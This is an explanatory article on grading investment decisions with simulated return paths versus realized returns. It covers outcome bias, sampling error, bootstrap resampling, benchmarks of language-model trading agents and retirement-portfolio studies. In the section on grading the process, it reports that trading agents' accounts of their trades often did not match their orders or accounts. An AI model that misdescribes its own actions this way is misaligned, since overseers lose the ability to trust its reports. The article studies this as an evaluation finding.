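# Grading portfolio decisions against simulated return distributions instead of realized paths

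## Why a decision might be graded on a distribution of outcomes

A portfolio decision divides money among assets such as stocks, bonds and cash before anyone knows their returns. Households, pension trustees and fund managers make these decisions, and more recently so do programs built on language models. Someone usually has to judge the decision afterwards, such as an employer setting a bonus, a researcher comparing trading programs, or an engineer training a program by rewarding its better choices. The obvious method is to wait and see what the portfolio earns. The alternative is to build a model of the market, simulate the same portfolio in many possible futures, and grade the decision on the whole spread of results.

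Write w for the decision, as a list of weights (the share of the money in each asset), and r for the path of market returns that followed it. Only one such path ever occurs, the realized path. A utility function U turns a decision and a path into a number, higher for results that the investor would prefer. The first kind of grade is then

realized grade = U(w, r)

For the second kind, a simulator (any procedure that produces possible return paths) supplies a scenario set of M paths, r₁ to r_M, and the grade is the average utility over them:

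simulated grade = (1/M) × [U(w, r₁) + U(w, r₂) + … + U(w, r_M)]

A grade can also use a summary of the simulated paths other than the average. A retiree may care most about the share of paths on which the money runs out, but one realized path shows only whether it ran out on that path. Either grade, simulated or realized, becomes a label when someone uses it to train or evaluate a model.

Most labels for trading programs are based on realized returns. *Trading-R1* (2025), a method for training a language model to trade, measures how much a stock's return exceeds or trails the market's over a fixed number of steps after the decision. It then rewards the model according to how well its call, on a five-step scale from −2 to 2, matched that difference. *MemTrial* (2026), which studies programs that learn from a memory of earlier decisions, uses a certainty equivalent, the riskless return that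 an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. It computes this from the realized return after trading costs and the variance of the daily returns. A common formula based on return and variance is U = R − (γ/2)V, where R is the portfolio's return on the path, V is its variance, and γ is how much the investor dislikes risk.

### Outcome bias

Judging a decision by its result is a mistake when the result adds nothing about what the decision-maker could have known at the time. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and the standard demonstration is *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that will relieve a man's chest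 pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. Each student rated this case twice, far apart in the list, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one. The decision's mean rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, the gap was 0.70 points.

The sample of twenty students was small, and many of them remembered their first answer and repeated it, which would have shrunk the gap. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the physician or the patient made the choice. Participants who said that outcomes should not count also showed a gap of 0.64, though with a wide interval (0.21 to 1.08).

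In medical cases, readers may suspect that the doctor knew more than they do. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can know more than the odds. In one, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also lowered their rating of the cautious choice from 15.1 to 9.3 on learning that the gamble would have won. This second effect matters for investing because anyone judging an investor can also look up the returns of everything the investor declined to buy. The bias also appears when the stakes are real. In laboratory experiments, clients pay agents for investing the clients' money in a gamble with known odds. Clients who have seen the result pay more after a win than after a loss, although they can see exactly how much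 the agent put at risk.

Software that learns from results can also mistake bad luck for a bad decision. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) had 11 language models write a "lesson" from a single run in which an agent had used the more reliable of two tools and the tool had failed by chance. Fresh sessions of the same models then read the lesson alongside a long log of both tools' success rates and chose a tool for the next run. They picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was much smaller when the log included an explicit statement that failures were independent, and it varied considerably between models.

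Outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision, and Baron and Hershey specify when. They distinguish information that only the decision-maker had (actor information), information that only the judge has (judge information, which includes the outcome) and information that both had (joint information). If the judge does not know what the actor knew, a good outcome is some evidence that the actor knew something. A run of outcomes can also help everyone estimate the odds. Outcome bias is the effect the outcome still has on the judgment when the judge already has all the relevant information.

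### How much of one year is luck

Outcomes are a poor way to grade decisions in financial markets because they depend so much on luck. Suppose an investor must choose between holding all stocks and all cash, and the true distribution of the difference in their annual returns is known. Stocks beat cash by an average of 6 percentage points a year, and the difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 18 points and does not depend on the year before. An investor who cares only about the average should hold stocks.

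If the annual excess return of stocks over cash is normally distributed with a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 18, a grader who compares the two after one year will rank cash first whenever the excess return is below zero. This happens 37% of the time, because zero is a third of a standard deviation below the mean. More than one label in three is therefore wrong, even though stocks have a large and permanent advantage. Averaging over more years reduces the error slowly. The average of n years has a standard error of 18/√n points, and its sign is right with 95% probability when the true mean of 6 points equals 1.645 standard errors, which takes about 24 years.

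In this example, stocks have a Sharpe ratio, the mean excess return divided by the standard deviation of returns, of 6/18, or 0.33. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of roughly 1/√T, so one year of data gives a standard error of about 1 and a 95% interval about 3.9 wide. If the measured ratio were exactly 0.33, the interval would run from −1.6 to 2.3. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) computed such intervals for 26 runs of trading programs built on language models and found a median width of 3.9, which is wide enough to contain nearly every plausible Sharpe ratio.

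The 6-point advantage also makes realized grading look more reliable than it usually is, because few of the comparisons people want to make are so lopsided. Two competent managers may differ by 1 point a year. If the difference between their returns has a standard deviation of 6 points, the worse manager comes out ahead in 43% of years, and reaching 95% confidence takes almost a century of returns. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026), a benchmark for portfolio-managing programs, adds that a single period's returns favour whichever level of risk happened to suit that period. It therefore scores mainly the steps of the decision process and treats returns as secondary. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) starts from the more practical problem that the outcome of a long-term investment may not be known until years after someone has had to decide whether to trust the program that proposed it.

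### What simulation changes

A simulator can replace the year of waiting. Its builder estimates the mean from 30 years of past returns and draws M one-year paths. The resulting grade has two sources of error. The first is the finite number of paths, which contributes an error of 18/√M points. This is 0.18 points for 10,000 paths and can be made arbitrarily small by drawing more. The second is the estimate of the mean, which has a standard error of 18/√30, or 3.3 points, however many paths are drawn. Stocks get a lower grade than cash if the estimated mean falls below zero, which would take an error of 1.8 standard errors and has about a 3% chance of happening.

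Reducing the chance of a wrong label from 37% to 3% helps anyone who must judge a single decision. But the simulator's errors, unlike those from realized returns, affect every label at once. Suppose a grader uses realized returns to label 1,000 all-stock decisions, each with its own independent year. About 370 labels will be wrong, but the average of all 1,000 will be within about a point of the true 6, and a program that learns from all of them will learn to hold stocks. With the simulator, there is a 97% chance that all 1,000 labels are right and a 3% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. If they are wrong, they still agree with one another perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the labels alone.

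In symbols, write q(w) for the true expected utility of the decision. The two grades are

realized grade = q(w) + ε, with a new ε for each path

simulated grade = q(w) + b(w) + a sampling error that shrinks as M grows

where b(w) is the simulator's own error, the same every time it grades the same decision. Several works on machine-made trading strategies use the first line. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, split the market return into a part that the reasoning justified and a normally distributed noise term, and blame the noise for models that learn to buy past winners and invent reasons afterwards. *AlphaSchema* (2026), which searches for trading signals, draws a more comfortable conclusion from nearly the same equation: labels from single attempts add variance but leave the target of learning unchanged, because the noise averages to zero.

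Both readings depend on how independent the noise is from one label to the next, and in finance it often isn't independent. A thousand stock-heavy portfolios held through the same bad year all get bad labels. If a search tests every variant of a strategy on the same stretch of history, the luck in that stretch doesn't average out across the variants and can look like quality. This shared luck probably explains the behaviour that Sun and colleagues describe better than independent noise does. A model can memorize a stock that happened to rise throughout the training year, because the same luck affects hundreds of labels, but it can't memorize a disturbance that is new each time. Realized labels can therefore share an error too, but that error changes with the next year's returns, while b(w) stays the same until someone rebuilds the simulator.

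A thousand independent years do not exist. If the grader has only the 30 years used to build the simulator, the realized labels from those years average to the same estimate of the mean, with the same 3.3-point standard error. The simulator adds no data. It bases every label on the pooled 30-year history, which replaces the independent noise in each realized label with an error that all the labels share. Reducing the 3.3-point error requires information from outside those 30 years, such as a longer record, other countries' markets, or an assumption about what returns stocks must offer for anyone to hold them.

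The 3% chance of a wrong ranking also comes from an unusually easy comparison. If the investor's risk aversion in the formula above is γ = 3, the risk penalty on an all-stock portfolio is 4.9 points, which leaves stocks 1.1 points ahead of cash. The standard error of the simulator's mean is still 3.3 points, so the chance that the simulator ranks the two in the wrong order rises to 36%, even if its variance is exactly right. The best share in stocks for this investor is 62%. A simulator whose mean is one standard error too high would give its top grade to a 96% share, and one whose mean is one standard error too low would give it to a 28% share. Errors of that size are common, and a program trained on the labels would consistently settle on the wrong share.

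Simulation gives a usable answer about a single decision now, without waiting for decades of repetition. It also provides quantities that describe a distribution rather than any one path, such as the probability of a shortfall. Comparisons are cleaner too, because two portfolios can be tested on exactly the same simulated return paths.

### Three kinds of simulator

The oldest kind is parametric Monte Carlo. The builder specifies a probability model for returns, sets its parameters from data or judgement, and averages over many random paths. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to estimate what would happen to people who followed a language model's advice on saving and investing throughout their lives, since the real outcomes won't be known until about the 2090s. It simulates 1,000 people from age 22. Each year, every simulated person asks the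 language model a question written by a survey respondent of similar age and income, and follows the answer. Random draws for wages, job loss and asset returns then determine the person's finances for the next year, with returns on the broad stock index based on historical US data. A second set of simulated people gets the same draws but behaves optimally according to economic theory, so differences between the two sets reflect decisions rather than luck. The advice led to average stock holdings of around 65% and more than $1 million by retirement, but any such figure depends on the assumption that future stock returns will match past ones.

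A bootstrap makes new paths without a probability model, by drawing observed returns at random with replacement. One simulated decade might contain 1987 twice and 2008 not at all. This preserves the record's fat tails and other oddities, but it also preserves the record's average. Resampling the 30 years in the example gives paths whose mean is the 30-year mean, which still has a standard error of 3.3 points. Drawing single years also destroys any tendency of good and bad years to follow one another, so many studies resample runs of consecutive returns instead (a block bootstrap). Statisticians also use the bootstrap to put an interval around a statistic. Wang's intervals for Sharpe ratios are of this kind, and they describe the uncertainty of a realized grade rather than replace it.

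The third kind is a trained generator, usually a neural network that learns from historical data to produce new series resembling them. Nobody has to specify in advance how volatility clusters or how stocks and bonds move together in a crisis, but the assumptions become hard to find. The mean return is an explicit parameter in a parametric model, so a critic can dispute it, whereas in a generator it is a by-product of training and would usually have to be measured by drawing many paths. A generator that imitates its training data perfectly would also reproduce their average, with the same error as before.

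Corrections for the number of strategies tried also aim to remove luck from a track record, and they are easy to confuse with simulated grading. Suppose a researcher tries 20 trading rules on one year of history, none of which has any skill, and reports the best. Its Sharpe ratio will be about 1.9 on average because it is the highest of 20 results produced by luck. The deflated Sharpe ratio, the best known of these corrections, uses the realized path and adjusts the assessment of the best rule for the number tried. A simulated grade estimates how one decision would fare on paths that did not occur. Neither method replaces the other, because the best of 20 portfolios on a simulator may rank first due to the simulator's errors, and a correction for the number of rules still leaves the researcher with only one history, which may be short.

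### The date at which the simulator's data end

When a simulator grades a past decision, the end date of the data it was fitted to matters as much as the method, because data from after the decision let the outcome influence the grade. Suppose stocks beat cash by an average of exactly 6 points a year over the first 30 years. For the earlier investor with γ = 3, a simulator fitted to those years scores the all-stock portfolio 1.1 points above cash. In year 31, stocks trail cash by 40 points. Refitting the simulator to all 31 years lowers the mean to 4.5, so a decision to hold all stocks made at the start of year 31 now scores 0.3 points below cash, even with the estimate of risk unchanged. This is outcome bias again, but it is harder to spot because the grade comes from thousands of simulated paths and nobody looked at the outcome directly.

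Hindsight can enter through the choice of what to simulate, even without any refitting. Wang's benchmark covers 56 large US companies picked from today's list. In equal weights they returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, because companies that are large today are ones that did well. A simulator built on their histories would give the same advantage to any decision that favoured them. A pretrained language model can also add hindsight about dates before its training ended. Wang asked one, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For dates after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. If such a model writes or judges the scenarios, the simulator's data extends at least to the model's training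 cut-off, even if the builder's own data stops earlier.

The natural fix is to stop the data at the moment of decision, or safely before it. This keeps what Baron and Hershey call judge information out of the grade, but stopping early also leaves out information that the actor had. A simulator fitted to decades in which bonds yielded 7% will overstate what bonds can earn from a starting yield of 2%, which the investor could see on a screen. A builder can account for public facts like this by starting every path from the conditions of the day. Private knowledge and good analysis are harder to account for. If an investor can foresee some of the bad years and moves into cash ahead of them, a simulator that gives stocks their usual 6 points will lower her grade every time. Grades based on realized returns would eventually show that she was right, though by the arithmetic above that could take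 a long time.

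## A year of trading by language-model agents, graded on what happened

Most studies of trading programs built on language models report the return over a single, usually short, stretch of real market history. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 of these studies in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*. Ten had used real prices and given complete dates, and in eight of those ten the longest unbroken test lasted less than a year. Wang's benchmark has more data, with 91 runs of six models over three separate periods. It grades every run on real prices rather than simulated price paths, so it gives a fair idea of how much can be learned from carefully collected realized returns.

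### How the benchmark works

Each agent starts with $100,000 and chooses among 56 large US companies in 11 sectors. After every fifth trading day's close, a language model receives a prompt describing the market, its portfolio, and each stock's recent returns, technical indicators and headlines. It replies with a list of orders, which the benchmark fills at the next opening price, deducting trading costs. The agent can hold up to ten stocks and any amount of cash, but it can't borrow or sell short. The runs cover three periods: the rising market of 2 January to 11 November 2026, the bear market of 2022, and 2020, with its crash and rebound. The models come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and range from a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, to mid-sized commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the results don't cover the largest models.

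News can easily leak future information into a test on past data. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a program deciding at the 4 p.m. close also receives what companies announced that evening. Wang measured the effect on the 2026 data with a simple rule that bought a stock for a day after a headline about good earnings or a raised outlook, and sold it short after a bad one. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When it could act only on headlines already published, and only at the next open, it lost 0.07%. The benchmark therefore withholds every headline until after the minute it was published.

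Information also leaks through the models' memory, since all six finished training after 2022. Wang ran the periods both with real names and "blind", with companies, dates and price levels disguised. The named runs returned 1.3 percentage points more on average and had more market exposure, but showed no better stock picking.

An automatic check then looks for leaks in the finished runs. It replays the model's recorded orders in copies of the market where everything after a chosen cutoff day is random, and it fails the run if anything in the earlier prompts changes. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check. It missed 12 when the cutoffs were at fixed points in each period, because those leaks lasted only a day and the cutoffs fell on days when the agent made no decision. It caught all 48 when the cutoffs were on decision days.

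### Seeds, models and exposure

Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 points apart on average. The best model of 2026 averaged a return of 8.1% and the worst −0.6%, a gap of 8.7 points. If returns are roughly normal, an average difference of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of 4.6 points for a single run and 6.5 points for the difference between single runs of two models. The gap between the best and worst models is therefore only 1.3 standard deviations. The top four models averaged between 6.3% and 8.1%, and separating the first from the fourth with 95% confidence would take about 50 runs of each.

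Running each model more times averages out only the luck in its answers. Fifty runs per model would show fairly precisely which one did best in the 2026 market, but every run would still be affected by whatever luck there was in that market. GPT-5.6 Luna had the second-best average in 2026 and the worst average in the blind runs of 2020.

To separate stock picking from simply holding the market, Wang fits an equation to each run's daily returns:

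return over cash = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + noise

The β terms measure the portfolio's exposure to the whole market and to three styles of stock: small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Alpha (α) is the part of the return that these exposures do not explain. In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return. No run had a significant alpha, but only a large alpha would have been detectable. A single run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so an agent would have to beat the return explained by its exposures by about 14% a year for its alpha to be significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

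Exposure also explains why all six models lost less in 2022 than SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They had only 44% of their money in stocks on average, so their smaller losses aren't evidence of skill.

### What followed 9,101 trades

Each run produces only one return but about a hundred trades, and Wang scores each trade. A buy's score is the stock's return minus SPY's over the next five trading days, and a sell's score is the negative of that difference. The average score over 9,101 buys and sells was −0.10%, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%, and half of the trades scored above zero.

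The count overstates the evidence because the agents all trade on the same days. The three periods contain only about 144 decision days, and Wang's interval accounts for this by clustering trades by day. The interval still does not rule out a useful edge, since a portfolio that beat SPY by 0.09% every week would beat it by more than 4% a year.

The stocks that the agents bought beat SPY by 0.18% over the next five days, which was not statistically significant. The stocks they sold beat it by a significant 0.32%, and Wang concludes that the agents tended to sell too early. Much of this result probably comes from the list of companies, which was chosen with hindsight. An equal-weighted portfolio of the list beat SPY by an average of 9.5 percentage points per period, or about 0.2% every five days. Almost any stock on the list would have looked good against the index, whether the agent had just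 bought or sold it. After 20 days, the stocks bought were 1.01% ahead of SPY and the stocks sold were 0.94% ahead.

### Swapping the stocks and keeping the market

A fairer comparison sets each choice against other choices from the same list. Wang does this with random portfolios:

1. Take the run's record of how much money was in each stock on each day.
2. Replace each stock with a random one from the same sector, keeping the dates and the weights. If the agent had 10% in Nvidia on some day, the random portfolio has 10% in another technology company.
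3. Work out what this portfolio would have earned at the prices that actually occurred.
4. Repeat 200 times, and find the percentage of random portfolios that the agent beat.

A separate version swaps the stock in each buy or sell 1,000 times and compares the average five-day results.

In the notation U(w, r) for the utility of decision w on return path r, a simulator keeps w and draws new paths. The random portfolios keep r and draw new decisions w₁ to w_K:

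percentile rank = 100 × (number of wₖ with U(wₖ, r) below U(w, r)) / K

The method needs no model of returns because r is the realized path. It assumes only that a stock chosen without skill is as likely to do well as any other in its sector. The advantage of choosing from today's large companies cancels because the random portfolios are drawn from the same list. Much of the effect of market luck also cancels, because a bad year hurts the random portfolios as well as the agent's.

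An agent with no skill should rank 50 on average. The three comparisons gave these results:

| Comparison | Source of the random stocks | Mean percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| Single buys and sells | Same sector | 54 |
| Whole portfolios | Same sector | 48 |
| Whole portfolios | Any sector | 55 |

The first two test the choice of stocks within a sector. The third also measures the choice of sectors, and Wang interprets the rise from 48 to 55 as a small gain from that choice, but the evidence is weak. If the agents had no skill, their ranks would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the average of 91 independent runs would have a standard error of 3 points. But the runs repeat six models on three histories, so they aren't independent. If each of the 18 combinations counts once, the standard error is nearly 7 points, and all three averages are within one standard error of 50.

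The comparison doesn't measure how well the agents timed their moves between stocks and cash. They had 69% of their money in stocks before the 2020 crash, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the rebound. This bad timing lost them money but doesn't lower their percentile ranks, because every random portfolio holds the same cash on the same days.

The swaps also use only the returns that occurred. An agent that always buys the recent winners in each sector will rank high in a year when winners keep winning and low in a year when they fall back, whatever the seed. Drawing 200,000 random portfolios instead of 200 would measure its rank in a given year more precisely, but would add no information about other years.

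### Grading the process

If returns are such weak evidence, a grader can look at how the agent reached its decisions. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models trade ten stocks on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market between March and June 2026. It compared each agent's report of a trade with the order the agent sent and the change in the agent's account. Two annotators with finance backgrounds also checked whether the agent's reasons matched its sources, whether it had overlooked important facts, and whether it described its own account correctly. The list of important facts came from material available at the time, without later prices, which keeps outcome bias out of this part of the grade.

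Liu and colleagues found at least one gap at 73% of the 1,070 points where an agent traded, counting cases they couldn't verify as gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, 10.8%, and gaps at 68% of its trading points. Such gaps matter to anyone supervising an agent, but they don't necessarily cost money. When Liu and colleagues replayed the accounts without the flagged trades, the average return rose by 7.7 percentage points. Deleting the same number of buys and sells at random raised it by 4.9 percentage points on average, and the 7.7-point gain was within the range that random deletions produced. This control, like Wang's swaps, changes the decisions and keeps the real prices. The result suggests that much of the gain came from trading less in that market. Removing only the trades with poor evidence did better on risk-adjusted measures than nearly all the random deletions, though each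 model had run only once.

Qu and Chen's CLQT benchmark scores five aspects of an agent's process, including whether its trades follow from its own analysis and whether it keeps to its mandate. They ran each of five models over 26 fortnightly rounds, both as a single agent and as a committee of agents with fixed roles. The committee with the highest Sharpe ratio, 9.8, had completed only 5 of the 26 rounds and came last on the combined process score. Among the configurations that worked reliably, the one with the highest Sharpe ratio scored lowest on whether its trades followed from its stated analysis.

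They then removed parts of one agent, such as its memory and its access to news. Across repeated runs of the full agent, the Sharpe ratio had a standard deviation of 0.42, and no removal clearly changed the ratio by more than that. The most stripped-down version did about half the analysis and considered no new candidates, but its returns were similar.

Process scores can be noisy as well. One of the five scores measures how closely proposed trades follow informative signals rather than distractions. Qu and Chen say that it collapsed when they removed the agent's news, economic data and quantitative tools, but it fell only from 0.07 to −0.01, a range they consider indistinguishable from zero. The score also assumes that past price gains, earnings surprises and favourable news are informative. In Wang's data, good news barely predicted the following week's performance, with a rank correlation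 of 0.004 between a stock's news score and how far it then beat SPY. The two benchmarks use different news measures and horizons, so both could be right about their own data, but a grader who rewards attention to a useless signal will make the same mistake on every decision.

### Other futures and repeated moments

Another response is to test the agents on several possible futures. In *FORESIGHT-9*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2026) built nine, each running from July 2026 to the end of 2035, with crises such as a pandemic or an energy blockade. They ran two trading systems, each with two language models, through all nine futures, and also ranked the four combinations on real history from 2020 to 2026. The historical ranking agreed with the future rankings on only 17 of 54 pairwise comparisons, compared with 27 expected by chance, and the historical winner came first in one of the nine futures.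 These results are only descriptive, because there were just four combinations and each ran once per future. The systems had also learned from the same data used in the historical test, so the poor match partly reflects overfitting.

Grading the agents on the simulated futures has a more serious problem. Splitting the money equally among the 15 assets and restoring the equal split every ten trading days beat 31 of the 36 runs, while making the split once and leaving it alone beat only 3. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the way they built the price paths may explain part of the difference. They fixed each asset's price at the end of every stage in advance, and added random movements that had to cancel out by that point. An asset that rose above its path to that price therefore tended to fall back, and rebalancing profits from this by selling what has risen and buying what has fallen. Equal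 weighting also beat three of the four combinations on the real history, so its advantage isn't purely an artefact of the simulation, but the size of the advantage may be. The scenarios came from a debate among AI agents and have no probabilities attached, so an average over them doesn't estimate an expected return.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two fleets of trading agents. In the first, 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrency with their users' money for three weeks. The second had up to about 600 agents, mostly trading in paper accounts at live prices. The researchers saved 416 situations from seven days of the second fleet's operation, replayed them to three models, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best achievable result. The models' average shortfalls all lay between 2.63% and 2.64%, with overlapping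 intervals. The models differed far more in consistency. When asked to choose a trade three times in the same situation, Claude Fable 5 changed its answer in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 90 to 95%. These changes had no measurable effect on the quality of the choices.

Replay gives every model the same situations, which makes the models easy to compare, but those situations still come from one week in one market. Barton and colleagues warn that replay results don't show whether a model would make money in live trading. In their live record, even nearly identical agents could get opposite results. In one case, two agents had identical instructions and ran on schedules 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21.

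### The case for realized returns

People can accept realized returns without trusting a model of the market. A grader using the nine futures above might reward constant rebalancing because of how someone drew the paths, and a program trained on those grades would learn to rebalance. A return computed from real prices can be due to luck, but not to a pattern someone invented when drawing the paths. It is completely free of modeling assumptions only when the trades are real too. Wang has to assume a formula for trading costs, and most of the second fleet in Barton and colleagues' record traded on paper, with no slippage (the price getting worse as an order fills) and no charges for holding leveraged positions.

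Grading on real prices also rewards an agent for using information that no simulator contains. Suppose an agent buys a stock after reading that the company has raised its profit forecast. A simulator fitted to past prices has no paths that depend on that headline, so it gives the purchase the same grade as a random purchase of the same stock. To reward the agent for reading the news, the builder would have to decide in advance what the news was worth, and would then be grading the agent against that opinion rather than against the market's actual response, which is independent of the builder.

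Wang's benchmark found no clear evidence that headlines improved the models' returns. Two of the models traded all three periods again, first without headlines and then with headlines about the wrong companies. Their returns changed by an average of −0.3 points without headlines and −2.2 points with the wrong ones, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. A price simulator could not have tested whether the headlines helped, because its prices would not have responded to them. Real prices made the test possible, but the result was imprecise. Over 18 pairs of runs, the interval for the effect of removing headlines was −3.4 to 2.7 points, and more runs would still cover the same three markets.

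## Stocks or bonds for retirement: how the resampling method changes the verdict

A couple that picks a retirement portfolio at 25 may still be living on it at 90, which is too long to wait to judge the choice. Past returns don't help much either, since the US record from 1890 to 2023 contains only four non-overlapping 30-year periods. Researchers therefore often grade retirement portfolios on simulated lifetimes built from resampled past returns. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2024) did this in *Beyond the Status Quo*, using the records of 39 developed countries. They concluded that a US couple should hold a third of its savings in domestic stocks, two-thirds in international stocks, and almost no bonds at any age. The usual advice is to hold both stocks and bonds and shift towards bonds with age. Their conclusion depends partly on how they resampled the returns and partly on which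 countries' returns they used.

### Grading one portfolio

For each country and month, the data give the inflation-adjusted return on domestic stocks, international stocks (all the other developed markets, weighted by size), ten-year government bonds and short-term government bills. There are 31,801 country-months. The records of five countries, including the US, start in 1890, and the others start later. One simulated lifetime works like this:

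1. A couple starts work at 25. A model of US earnings generates their incomes and any spells without work, and each partner saves 10% of income in any year when it reaches $15,000. Official mortality tables determine how long each of them lives.
2. The simulator supplies a monthly return for each asset until the second partner dies.
3. At 65, the couple retires and withdraws 4% of its savings in the first year, then the same amount adjusted for inflation every year. It also receives Social Security, the US state pension, which is its main support if the savings run out.
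4. The grade for that lifetime is the couple's utility from retirement spending and from the money left at death:

U = Σ (Cₜ/√Hₜ)^(1−γ)/(1−γ) + θ(B + k)^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here Cₜ is spending in month t of retirement, Hₜ is the number of partners alive, B is the bequest, and θ and k determine how much the couple values it. Risk aversion, γ, is 3.84.

Anarkulova and colleagues test every fixed portfolio whose weights are whole percentages on the same million lifetimes and returns, and compare the average U. To express differences in utility in a familiar unit, they calculate the share of income a couple with another portfolio would have to save to match the average U of a couple that saves 10% and holds the best portfolio.

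| Portfolio | Savings rate needed | Mean wealth at 65 | Chance of running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% domestic and 67% international stocks | 10.0% | $1.07m | 7.0% |
| Target-date fund | 16.1% | $0.77m | 19.7% |
| Domestic stocks only | 16.3% | $1.02m | 17.1% |
| 60% domestic stocks, 40% bonds | 19.3% | $0.71m | 16.9% |
| Bills only | 56.2% | $0.27m | 38.9% |

A target-date fund, the usual default in US workplace pensions, shifts from stocks to bonds as its owner ages.

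The 60/40 portfolio differs from the best one in holding bonds and no international stocks. Replacing 40% of the best portfolio with bonds, and keeping the rest split between domestic and international stocks, raises the required savings rate from 10.0% to 15.4%. The 60/40 portfolio requires 19.3%, so bonds account for a little over half of the gap between it and the best portfolio, and the lack of international stocks accounts for the rest.

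### Three ways to resample a record

The simplest bootstrap draws each month of a simulated lifetime independently from the historical record. As a result, a crash is no more likely to be followed by a recovery than by another crash, and inflationary months no longer cluster together.

Drawing all the assets' returns from the same month preserves how they move together. If the simulator drew stocks and bonds from different months, they would be uncorrelated, and a portfolio of both would usually look too safe. Strategies that react to news or economic data also need those inputs from the same dates as the returns. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) resamples asset returns, trading volumes and economic series together, then re-estimates and reruns six strategies on each new history. Its main strategy showed no clear advantage over the other five in Sharpe ratio, although 100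 resampled histories allow only a rough test.

Resampling months independently removes any relationship between asset returns that takes years to develop. In the lifecycle data, the correlation between bonds and domestic stocks is 0.21 over a month and 0.45 over 30 years. Independent resampling would give 0.21 at both horizons.

*Are target date funds dinosaurs?* (2017) uses a block bootstrap instead, building each 30-year path from 15 two-year blocks that each start in a random month. Returns keep their historical order within blocks but not between them, and the breaks fall at the same points on every path. Months near either end of the record also appear less often because fewer blocks can include them.

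The stationary bootstrap, which Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano introduced in 1994, uses blocks of random length. After each month, the simulator moves to the next month of the record with probability 1 − 1/L or jumps to a random month with probability 1/L, so the average block is L months long. A jump is equally likely after any month, so the simulated returns have the same statistical properties throughout the path, which is what "stationary" means. A block that reaches the end of the record continues from the beginning, so the months near the ends appear as often as any others. *Neural Network Approach to Portfolio Optimization with Leverage Constraints* (2023) points out that setting L = 1 is the same as drawing months independently.

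The value of L determines which patterns survive. Two months that are h months apart on the simulated path come from the same block with probability

(1 − 1/L)^h

Anarkulova and colleagues use blocks that average 120 months. At that length, months a year apart share a block 90% of the time, months ten years apart 37% of the time, and months 30 years apart 5% of the time. With blocks that average two years, months a year apart share a block 60% of the time, and months ten years apart less than 1% of the time. Two-year blocks can therefore reproduce many crashes and quick rebounds, but not a decade of high inflation.

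The drawback of longer blocks is that a record contains fewer separate examples of them. A 134-year record has 13 separate ten-year blocks. *Risk Measures for DC Pension Plan Decumulation* (2025) used a standard algorithm to choose a block length for each of stocks and bonds, settled on about two years for sampling the two together, and reported results for a range of lengths. *Money-Back Tontines for Retirement Decumulation* (2026) applied a similar rule to four assets and arrived at a few years. Anarkulova and colleagues chose much longer blocks, of ten years, to capture slow changes in returns.

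The resampling also draws each block from a random country. A couple whose second partner dies at 89, the median age, lives through six or seven blocks, and their returns might switch from France in the 1960s to Australia in the 1920s. Where two blocks join, stock valuations and interest rates can change completely without producing a gain or loss for investors. A path can leave a country just after a crash and miss the recovery, so even ten-year blocks lose some of the long-run pattern in returns.

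### How the order of returns can reverse a ranking

The variance ratio measures how risk grows with the length of the investment:

VR(T) = variance of the T-year log return / (T × variance of the one-year log return)

Log returns add up from year to year, and if the years are independent, their variances do too. The variance ratio, which is the variance of the multi-year log return divided by the number of years times the one-year variance, is then 1 at every horizon. It is below 1 if good years tend to follow bad ones, and above 1 if bad years tend to follow bad ones. Resampling years independently forces the ratio to 1 in the simulation. If the true ratio at 30 years is 0.6, the simulated standard deviation is about 29% too high, since 1/√0.6 ≈ 1.29.

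An error of this size can change which asset gets the better grade. Suppose stocks have a mean log return of 5% a year after inflation, with a standard deviation σ of 18%, and the investor could instead lock in 2% a year with an inflation-protected bond. If log returns are normally distributed and the investor has constant relative risk aversion γ, the certainty equivalent of stocks per year is

mean log return − ((γ − 1)/2) × VR × σ²

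With γ = 3, independent resampling gives stocks 5 − 3.24, or about 1.8%, so the bond ranks first. With a ratio of 0.6, the figure for stocks rises to 5 − 0.6 × 3.24, or about 3.1%, and stocks rank first.

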